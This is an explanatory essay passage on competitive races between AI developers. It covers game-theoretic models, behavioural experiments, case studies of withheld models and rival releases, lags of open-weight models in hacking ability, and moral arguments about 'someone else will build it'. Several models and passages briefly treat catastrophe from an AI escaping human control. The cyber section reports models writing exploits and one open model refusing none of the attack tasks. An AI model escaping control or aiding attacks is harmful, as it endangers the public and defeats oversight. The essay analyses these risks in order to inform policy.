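The August 2026 essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quantifies the dispute. If one side builds superintelligence, it either wins, gaining W, or loses control of it, which harms everyone by D. When the probability of losing control is above W/(W + D), building alone is worse than a joint pause, and the two sides are in a stag hunt. This threshold is 50% if losing control is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The threshold does not depend on how bad it is to come second,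 so Aschenbrenner's fear of that outcome cannot turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

A greater loss from coming second can still make a pause much harder to reach, because each side must be more confident that the other will pause too. Take the essay's model with W at 1, D at 9 and a 20% chance of losing control. If the loss from coming second is 1, each side should pause when it is more than 44% sure that the other will. If the loss is 5, it has to be more than 71% sure. Grace and Aschenbrenner could therefore agree that this is a stag hunt and still disagree about whether to trust a rival. A commenter on the essay argued that a leader who hopes AI will save him from ageing and death may value winning so highly that he would race even if he were sure the other side would pause.

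Grace's argument concerns a disaster that strikes the developers along with everyone else. It therefore extends to misuse that could kill on a vast scale, but it hardly applies to fraud or harassment, which harm other people rather than the developer who races ahead.

### A race in which safety costs speed

In the discussion so far, each developer has had only two choices. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets developers choose how much care to take as n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e is the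 loser's enmity towards the winner. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If e is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

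s = μ/(e × n),

or at complete safety if that comes to more than 1. Each team in a crowded race has less to lose by cutting corners, because it probably wouldn't have won otherwise.

When each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the greatest risks. When everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins and takes only as much care as its lead allows, choosing a safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by e, again up to 1. The table gives the resulting probability of disaster when μ is 1.

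| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Risk also falls as μ rises, because skill then matters more than corner-cutting. With two bitter enemies and μ at 4, the three probabilities are 0%, 8% and 23%. Adding teams nearly always raises the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. In that case, a weak, reckless team is unlikely to win against many others. With full enmity and μ at 8, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 1.6%.

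Enmity (e) connects this model with the "better us than them" argument. If a company becomes convinced that its rivals would be terrible winners, its own e rises, and the model predicts that it will take less care itself, whether or not that belief is justified.

The results depend on the strong assumptions that teams choose once and can't react to one another, that the race has a single finish, and that only the winner's carelessness can do harm. The last assumption is badly wrong for misuse, which is a weakest-link problem because a developer that comes third can still supply the attacker. Extra developers therefore probably increase the danger of misuse more than the model implies, and the exception at high μ is not reassuring.

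### Newer models of the race

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other's progress and choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, which is slower than full speed. Once the leading firm's progress gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster could occur that would end both firms' profits. Each firm's profit rises with its own progress at a rate α and falls with its rival's progress at a rate β.

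The outcome depends on λ, a single measure of how dangerous it is to race:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they can't sustain a lasting slowdown.
- If λ is between that value and (1 − g)α, they may race or keep to a safe pace, and either choice is stable once both make it.
- If λ is higher still, keeping to a safe pace is stable and all-out racing isn't.

When danger is low, both firms prefer to race, as in the deadlock in the example. In the middle range, they face an assurance game. The prisoner's dilemma no longer arises, because a firm that speeds up can expect its rival to respond. With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case with λ at 0.9, where the leader gets 0.3396 if it slows down and its rival doesn't, and 0.3448 if it races at once. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep the leader racing,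 even though both firms would be better off if both slowed down.

In this model, only the most advanced firm creates risk, so when danger is highest, the leader gains from slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. This result also doesn't carry over to misuse, where a follower can do the damage.

Fudenberg and Koh also found that secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys a model, the firm can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range, the firms can then keep to a safe pace only if the delay is short. Armstrong and colleagues had earlier found that information makes races more dangerous. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so knowing that a rival is close just gives them a reason to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose repeatedly and can use the information to detect cheating. AI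 companies release new models every few months, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems to fit them better.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to estimate how much competition affects the speed and risk of AI development. The model covers the period between AI that can automate programming and AI that surpasses the best human experts. In the model, three competing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that serves their joint interest, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, the others slow down somewhat, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. The laboratories hurry mainly because they are competing for commercial leadership, and less because each ignores the danger it creates for the others.

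These figures describe a scenario and aren't forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumed how much computing power the laboratories would devote to research and set the strength of the contest so that they would choose that amount, which partly built in a large role for the contest. Averaged over two methods of calculation, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but that share falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

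One of Gan's results would be dangerous to apply to misuse. In Gan's model, where the catastrophe is an AI that escapes human control, if every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to a common pace. But publication would also give the discoveries to anyone who wanted to misuse them.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, studied firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical market size, the firms are again in a prisoner's dilemma, and they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

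### Experiments with people and with AI models

These models assume that firms calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, instead analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, Safe development moved a player forward one step and Unsafe development one and a half. Safe earned 1 if the rival also chose Safe and 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe, while Unsafe earned 2.4 and 2 in the same cases. After the first five rounds, each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. The player in front won a prize of 100 but might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

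The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. People took no less risk when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices. The researchers then searched the data for other patterns. The clearest was that people copied their rivals. For a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this pattern was weaker, and in one version of the analysis it could easily have been chance.

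The self-fulfilling expectation depends on copying, so the result supports that part of the theory, though only moderately, because the researchers found the pattern after examining the data. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much risk people would have taken without one. It also involved no harm to outsiders. The payoffs in each round were ordered as in a deadlock, with both players earning more when both were unsafe than when both were safe, and the only reason for restraint was the danger to a player's own winnings. A developer whose model helps fraudsters faces less danger of that kind, so it has even less reason for restraint than these players had.

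*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares the human players with AI models playing the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Most of the models kept to a few patterns of play, though about half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none of the common ones. As a group, the people used every pattern the researchers identified.

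Pham and colleagues give good reasons not to trust tests of agreements between developers on simulated companies yet. In a separate check, Qwen2.5-7B, an older, small model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. In another test, renaming the choices "P" and "Q" and swapping which letter meant Safe changed how the model played, though the game was the same.

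## Do others in fact build what one developer withholds?

Games and simulated companies can show how expectations about rivals shape behaviour, but only real cases can show whether those expectations are right. A developer who predicts that others will build what it withholds may mean any of four things:

- Someone will build it eventually.
- Someone will build it soon, before a delay could do much good.
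- The rival's version will be as dangerous, with safeguards no stronger.
- The rival will do this regardless of what the developer does.

The claim that someone will eventually build the same model is the easiest to defend, but it does little to justify releasing the model today. If an unguarded model enables 1,000 frauds a month and a rival will release one in six months, waiting prevents 6,000 frauds. If banks needed a fixed time after any release to adapt, waiting would only postpone those frauds. To show that waiting achieves nothing, a developer also needs the other three claims.

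### Text, faces, pictures and voices

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote far more fluently than its predecessors, but published only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam, so it planned to release larger versions in stages. On 20 August it reported that more than five groups it had spoken with had replicated GPT-2, but that nobody had yet published a full-size model. Two days later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent master's graduates of Brown University, published one. They used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, and their model had no safeguards. OpenAI released its own full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

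Several groups could therefore have published within six months, and nearly all of them chose not to. Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, announced in June 2019 that he would release his own copy of GPT-2, but changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere because he didn't want to set a precedent for overriding another developer's caution. As the weakest-link rule predicts, this restraint stopped mattering once one pair published. But the case is poor evidence about harm, because GPT-2 turned out to be less useful to fraudsters than OpenAI had feared.

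Face search took much longer to spread. In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said the company had built a tool to identify people from photographs but withheld it because people could use it in very bad ways. The first well-known public equivalent was probably FindFace, which two Russian developers launched in February 2016 to match photographs with profiles on the social network VKontakte. Within months, people were using it to identify and harass women who had appeared in pornography. Clearview AI, an American company founded in 2017, collected billions of photographs from the web. When Kashmir Hill exposed it in the New York Times in January 2020, more than 600 police forces and other agencies had started using it within the past year. The newspaper later reported that investors and their friends had also used the app, one of them to identify his daughter's date.

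Google's decision didn't prevent face search, but no popular version appeared for about five years. Hill also reported that Facebook had built such a tool and kept it in-house. The two companies that could most easily have offered face search to everyone didn't, and small companies with less to lose offered it instead.

A rival released an image generator openly about four and a half months after OpenAI announced one with restricted access. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes images from written descriptions, on 6 April 2022. It admitted users gradually and barred violent, sexual and political images. In May Google described a comparable system, Imagen, but declined to release it, partly because of possible misuse. On 22 August the start-up Stability AI published Stable Diffusion as an open-weight model, with a filter that users could easily remove. OpenAI dropped its waiting list five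 weeks later.

This time serious misuse followed. In October 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported finding nearly 3,000 illegal AI-generated images of child sexual abuse on a single forum. Offenders favoured open models they could run on their own machines. OpenAI's restrictions on DALL-E 2 would have blocked this, so the rival product was much more dangerous.

OpenAI's Voice Engine is a clear case of a developer holding back too late to make much difference. On 29 March 2024, OpenAI announced that the tool could copy a voice from a 15-second recording, but that it would not release the tool widely yet, partly because of the risks in an election year. The start-up ElevenLabs had released a voice-cloning tool to the public in January 2023, and within days people had used it to make celebrities appear to say hateful things. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire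 received calls that imitated President Biden's voice, and investigators traced the fake voice to ElevenLabs' technology.

A year after OpenAI's announcement, Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tested six voice-cloning products. Four, from ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, had no meaningful check that the speaker had consented. Users only had to tick a box saying they had the right to copy the voice. Descript and Resemble AI had made it harder to clone a voice without consent. OpenAI still hadn't released Voice Engine widely, which may have prevented some casual misuse, but a determined fraudster could use other products instead.

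### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it from the public until it had safeguards for the model's most dangerous abilities. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), the model could find security flaws on a scale no human could match and write exploits, the programs that take advantage of such flaws. Selected companies got access through Project Glasswing. A source told Axios that OpenAI was already finalising a similar model for a small group of customers.

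OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, sixteen days after Anthropic's announcement. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the model succeeded 71.4% of the time on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Sceptics concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated.

A broader comparison favours Anthropic's account. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined the results of about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the existing trend (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and both models were near the maximum score on several of the older tests.

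Mythos Preview's advantage was less clear at finding flaws than at exploiting them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, had already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw that the others had missed. The surge in flaws found by Glasswing members might have come from the money they spent looking. So within about two weeks, OpenAI may have matched Mythos Preview at finding flaws, but probably not at exploiting them.

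Anthropic itself then offered the public much of the withheld capability. On 9 June it released Mythos 5, a slightly stronger model with restricted access, along with Fable 5, a public version. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the release, describes filters that catch requests about hacking, biology and other sensitive subjects and either refuse them or pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the company developed the Fable models to release "Mythos-level capabilities more broadly". Ordinary customers therefore waited nine weeks for that capability, and fraudsters who tried Fable 5 still had to get past the filters.

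By August, OpenAI had nearly matched Mythos 5 at writing exploits. Its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5% on ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 real flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser, and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports these figures, which come from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

Open-weight models took longer. NIST reported that when AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, it took full control of the target in none of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but delayed publishing its parameters for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws. That was slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8%, but GLM-5.3 scored only 54.4% on ExploitBench.

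Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, argued that GLM-5.3 had passed the threshold set by Mythos Preview and that little had changed. The evidence for his first claim is weak. Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated, meaning the best models all score too close to the practical maximum for the test to separate them. The exploit-writing scores show a large gap. *Open-weight models*, a list of Epoch AI's findings, puts GLM-5.3 where the best closed models stood six or seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that was January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

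The first convincing match was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October and whose parameters it published in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports similar results for the two models on three new simulated networks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack on a small company's network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. Neither broke into the hardest network. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better, and nobody was defending the networks. But Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. Since Mythos 5 is only modestly better than the withheld model, Mythos Preview, an open-weight model probably matched Mythos Preview after about seven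 months.

It is too early to say how much misuse this has caused. In early October, Lambert wrote that an accidental open release of Mythos Preview in April would have left the world "more or less fine". A wave of serious flaws then came to light, and in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) he largely stood by his view but admitted to being nervous. Even if GLM-5.3 was as capable as he thought, a fairly quiet September does not show that April would have been quiet too, because software makers had had months to use Mythos Preview to repair flaws by the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3's parameters. In November, British officials reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks, but this doesn't settle the matter either, because those attackers mostly relied on older abilities.

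| Withheld system | Announcement | Comparable system from others | Interval | Safeguards on the rival system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full size | February 2019 | Gokaslan and Cohen's copy, August 2019 | 6 months | None |
| Google's face search | 2011 | FindFace, February 2016; Clearview AI, in wide police use by 2019 | About 5 years; about 8 years | Few on FindFace; Clearview chose its customers |
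| DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 4½ months | A removable filter |
| Voice Engine | March 2024 | ElevenLabs, January 2023 | 14 months before the announcement | Weak at first; still only a tick-box for consent in 2025 |
| Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026, on some tests | 16 days | Filters and monitoring by OpenAI |
| Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, parameters published November 2026 | About 7 months | No refusals in AISI's tests |

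Someone built an equivalent in all five cases, at times ranging from before the announcement to five years after it. The rival versions also differed in how dangerous they were. Google guarded Imagen at least as closely as OpenAI guarded DALL-E 2, whereas Stability AI gave up control of its model altogether. A developer that predicts "others" will go ahead should therefore say which others, because the competitor it watches most closely may be careful, and criminals may get their version from a company it has hardly heard of.

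### How far behind are open-weight models?

For a malicious user who wants an unguarded model, what matters is when a capability appears in a model that he can download. Several groups now estimate this delay by finding how long ago a closed model first performed as well as today's best open one. The programmer yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives the rule as a formula:

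gap = D − T,

where D is the open model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high.

Epoch AI applies the same idea to its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Among closed models, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 that November, so Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind. The average lag for the best open models since January 2026 was four months, up from about three in October 2025.

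The result for any single model is uncertain. Kimi K2.6's score has a confidence interval of 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom of that range it would have matched GPT-5, which is eight months older, and at the top it would have beaten every closed model then on the market. The uncertainty in these comparisons is smaller than the interval implies, because some errors raise or lower all the scores together, but a one-month difference between two estimates still means little.

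In July AISI compared the success rates of open and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and in simulated networks, and found that the open models lagged by four to seven months. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model in June, was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, from February, and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December.

| Source | Ability | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
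| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 through most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The sources agree on a lag of several months but not on whether open models are further behind in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI's figures suggest that they are, and CAISI's suggest the opposite for GLM-5.2. The choice of tests probably explains much of the disagreement. Open models do better on short tasks than on long attacks, so a test of short tasks will show a smaller lag. Tests also hide the leading models' advantage when those models already score near the maximum.

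All these estimates measure the age of abilities that open models have already matched, so the next match may take longer if the leading developers have just made a big advance. In July AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat the leap made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since repeated much of it, five months after Mythos 5, and AISI now thinks the lag has "broadly held". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects today's best closed abilities to reach open-weight models in 2027.

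Release dates can also mislead. A developer has a model before announcing it, so the lag in what companies can build is longer than the lag between their releases. The delay before malicious users can run a model without safeguards ends when its parameters are published, which for Kimi K3.1 Pro was about a month after release. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14, but this doesn't measure the lag of open-weight models, since some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open.

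A lag of four to seven months can support withholding a model that finds software flaws, because software makers can repair a flaw in a web browser in far less time. But the lag is short compared with the time it takes to pass a law, and it can count against withholding a model whose dangers would take years to reduce.

### How a leader speeds up its followers

Rivals may catch up quickly because the leader helped them, so a short interval between the leader's system and theirs doesn't prove that they would have built it without that help. Even announcing a result helps, because rivals learn that the goal is achievable and worth paying for. They can then skip some dead ends and ask investors for money to copy something that works.

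Publishing the method helps others more. OpenAI withheld GPT-2's parameters, but its paper described the model's design and explained that the training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved of. Gokaslan and Cohen rebuilt that collection and followed the published method. While OpenAI was restricting access to DALL-E 2, its competitor Stable Diffusion was using a part that OpenAI had made. To interpret users' descriptions, Stable Diffusion used the text-reading half of CLIP, a program for matching words with pictures, whose parameters OpenAI had published.

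Selling access to a model makes it possible for rivals to distill it. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as leading American models in two security companies' tests, and researchers at one of them, Graphistry, suggested that it might be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8". GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were both on general sale, unlike Mythos Preview. The suggestion is unconfirmed, and GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, didn't respond to a request for comment from Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). If it is true, OpenAI and Anthropic supplied part of the rival capability that they cite as a reason to keep developing AI.

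Keeping results secret may once have slowed a rival considerably. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that pure graphite could help sustain a nuclear chain reaction. German physicists measured impure graphite, got a discouraging result and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, since the German programme had other problems.

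Some rivals do develop the same capabilities independently. ElevenLabs was selling cloned voices more than a year before OpenAI announced Voice Engine. OpenAI was finalising its own hacking model on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so that announcement can't have caused it. Dangerous abilities can also arise as by-products of ordinary training. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, but according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, its skill at exploiting them grew more than the company had intended, and its ExploitBench score was more than twice its predecessor's. Any developer that trains hard for programming may see similar unintended gains.

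Rivals can also copy a developer's caution. When Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's parameters, it gave selected security partners early access and promised to widen the group through "a consistent and responsible process". Baptista and Chen reported that the wording echoed Project Glasswing, and quoted an observer who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. The planned delay was only two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), while Anthropic's restrictions on its Mythos models continue. Still, Anthropic's example probably had some influence, because a company indifferent to its rivals' behaviour would have had no reason to borrow their language.

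### Technologies that people held back

Even the claim that someone will eventually build a withheld technology has exceptions outside AI. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas argued that technological restraint has been more common than people tend to assume. The research group AI Impacts has collected examples of technologies that people abandoned or greatly slowed despite strong reasons to pursue them.

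Human cloning is perhaps the best-known example of restraint. Scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997 and of two monkeys in 2018, but nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives a less familiar example. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus from the 1970s until the 2000s, though the bacterium kills about half a million people a year. Restraint isn't always wise, but this case shows that people may hold back from a technology even when they have a strong reason to develop it.

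Nuclear weapons have also spread much more slowly than many people feared. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. Biological weapons are a more discouraging case. The United States renounced them in 1969, but its main rival, the Soviet Union, secretly expanded its programme after signing a treaty that banned them. The treaty, which most countries eventually joined, and the stigma may still have deterred others.

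These examples show that a technology isn't inevitable just because somebody would gain from it, but they are weaker evidence about AI models. A country that wants a nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can look for, and a doctor who cloned a child would risk going to prison and losing his career to serve a small market. AI developers expect enormous profits, and anyone can copy a finished model at almost no cost. Recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, may be a closer comparison. Scientists paused some of it in 1974, agreed on precautions at a conference in Asilomar, California, the next year, and then resumed the work more safely.

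The historical record is also biased towards failed restraint, as Maas pointed out, because successful restraint leaves little trace. Suppose twenty companies each quietly drop a dangerous product, and rivals later launch equivalents of five of them. Journalists investigating those launches discover that another company had held back first. The other fifteen products never appear, so nobody asks about them. The five known cases of restraint all failed, although restraint succeeded in fifteen of the twenty. Google's decision to withhold face search is famous largely because Clearview AI later launched its own.

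Historians can also make the opposite mistake of counting a commercial failure as restraint. A company that drops a product because it worked badly or would have lost money may later say it did so on principle.

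## If others will go ahead, is it right to go ahead too?

Suppose a developer knows that a rival will soon release an equally dangerous model without safeguards, whatever the developer does. Developers can seldom be sure of this, but it may sometimes be true. Whether the developer may then release its own model is a moral question, and philosophers have argued about similar cases for decades.

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, Bernard Williams (1973) described a new chemistry PhD called George who can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that George's refusal won't close the laboratory, and that the job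 will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

Utilitarians judge an act by its consequences for everyone, so they would tell George to take the job. His family gains and the weapons research goes more slowly. On this view, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, and it makes no moral difference that George would be doing the research himself.

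Williams thought this verdict was wrong. He held that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments he has built his life around. Utilitarianism requires him to set it aside because another man's ambitions have changed which choice has the best consequences, and Williams called this "an attack on his integrity". But he didn't think integrity always outweighs the consequences. In his companion example, a captain is about to have twenty captives shot and offers a visitor, Jim, the chance to save nineteen by shooting one himself. The captives beg Jim to accept, and Williams supposed that Jim probably should.

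Integrity is a better reason for a person to refuse than for a company, whose commitments can change with its board. But Williams's discussion also suggests a purely utilitarian reason for developers to refuse. He considered whether George's choice might set a precedent, and dismissed the idea because George isn't a public figure and other chemists have probably made up their minds already. A leading AI developer is in the public eye, and at least some of its rivals copy it, so a utilitarian could tell George to take the job and still tell the developer to hold back.

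### Does it matter who causes the harm?

Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, had more sympathy for the utilitarian side. He saw that "someone else will" could excuse almost anything, since there is always someone willing to work as a hired killer or a torturer. Yet he thought the argument very hard to refute if only consequences matter, and he rejected the usual reply, "What if everyone did that?" A scientist can answer that people should take such jobs only when someone equally qualified would otherwise take them, and that the outcome would be no worse if everyone followed that rule.

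Glover answered by counting the consequences more carefully. A scientist who turns down weapons work might do something useful instead, while the person who replaces him might not have. His refusal can also make the field a little less respectable among colleagues, whereas an applicant who fails to get the job will only complain about the shortage of posts. And he can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. These small effects can grow, as when a few people sell a currency and others lose confidence in it and sell too. Glover admitted that these considerations won't always be enough to justify refusing. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects may find that the consequences favour taking the job on balance.

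He was also suspicious of people who care too much about keeping their hands clean. He retold Dostoevsky's story of a wicked old woman in a burning lake. An angel tries to pull her out with an onion, because she once gave one to a beggar. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks.

Glover denied that one person's part counts for nothing when a harm is made up of many small contributions. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch. A week later, troubled by conscience, each instead takes one bean from each of the hundred plates. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but each plate held a hundred, so the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. Fraud is rather like this, because each poorly guarded model may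 add only slightly to the total. But when one model is enough for a particular attack, a second adds no further harm to divide.

Derek Parfit answered that case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, two people, X and Y, shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. If X hadn't fired, the man would still have died, and the same is true of Y. If we judge each person only by the difference their shot made, neither did anything wrong, which Parfit thought absurd. He proposed that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it does no harm by itself. Two developers are in much the same position as X and Y if, on the same day, they release unguarded models capable of the same attack.

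Usually one developer releases first, and Parfit described a case in which one person also acts first. X tricks a man into drinking poison that will soon kill him painfully. Y then saves someone else's life by an act that also kills the poisoned man, at once and without pain, and Y does this because the man is about to die anyway. Parfit's rule was that the people who together cause a harm are the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently. X could have prevented the death without Y's help, so Parfit blamed only X and thought Y acted rightly.

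Now suppose developer A publishes an unguarded model, and a month later developer B releases an equivalent one. If B released its model only because A did, A alone could have prevented the resulting attacks, and B resembles the second Y. If B was going to release anyway, both had to hold back to prevent the attacks, so B shares the blame. So a company that set its launch date before it heard about its rival's model can't use the rival as an excuse.

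Parfit also thought people shouldn't just choose the best act while taking everyone else's behaviour as fixed. They should also ask whether they belong to a group that could do better together, and persuade the group to do so if they can. A developer that has never asked its rivals to hold back hasn't met this standard.

*When is inefficacy objectionable*, a 2020 essay on a philosophy blog, defends the excuse that others will cause the harm anyway, provided they are certain to do so whatever one does. On this view, refusing to take part would then be pointless, and the fault lies with the others. Parfit's example of the two shots isn't a decisive reply, because much of what seems wrong there is that X and Y are both trying to kill someone. A developer isn't trying to help attackers, and its model may be useful to millions of honest people. But a developer can rarely be certain that others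 will cause the harm, as the defence requires.

### What if the developer isn't certain?

Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argued that an act can be wrong even if it will almost certainly make no difference. He imagined a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 causes 25 more chickens to suffer and die, so the expected effect of each purchase is one chicken. In general, if n people act, one of them triggers a total harm B, and their acts bring a total benefit g, the expected value of each act is

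(g − B)/n,

which is negative whenever the harm exceeds the benefit.

Suppose a developer is considering whether to release an unguarded model. An attack that would do $10 billion of damage will happen if any such model is available, and the developer is 90% sure that a rival will provide one anyway. There is then a 10% chance that the attack would happen only because of the developer's release, so the release does $1 billion of expected damage. If it would bring $300 million in benefits to the company and its customers, the developer would have to be more than 97% sure of its rival to justify it. For the same benefits, a more damaging attack would require the developer to be even more certain.

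Mark Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, disputes Kagan's solution. Slack in a supply chain can absorb a single purchase, so the expected effect of that purchase may be much smaller than the average effect of a purchase. Likewise, if ten equally capable, unguarded AI models are already available, the eleventh has almost no chance of being decisive, while the first probably had a large one. It would therefore be a mistake to treat each model's expected effect as an eleventh of the harm.

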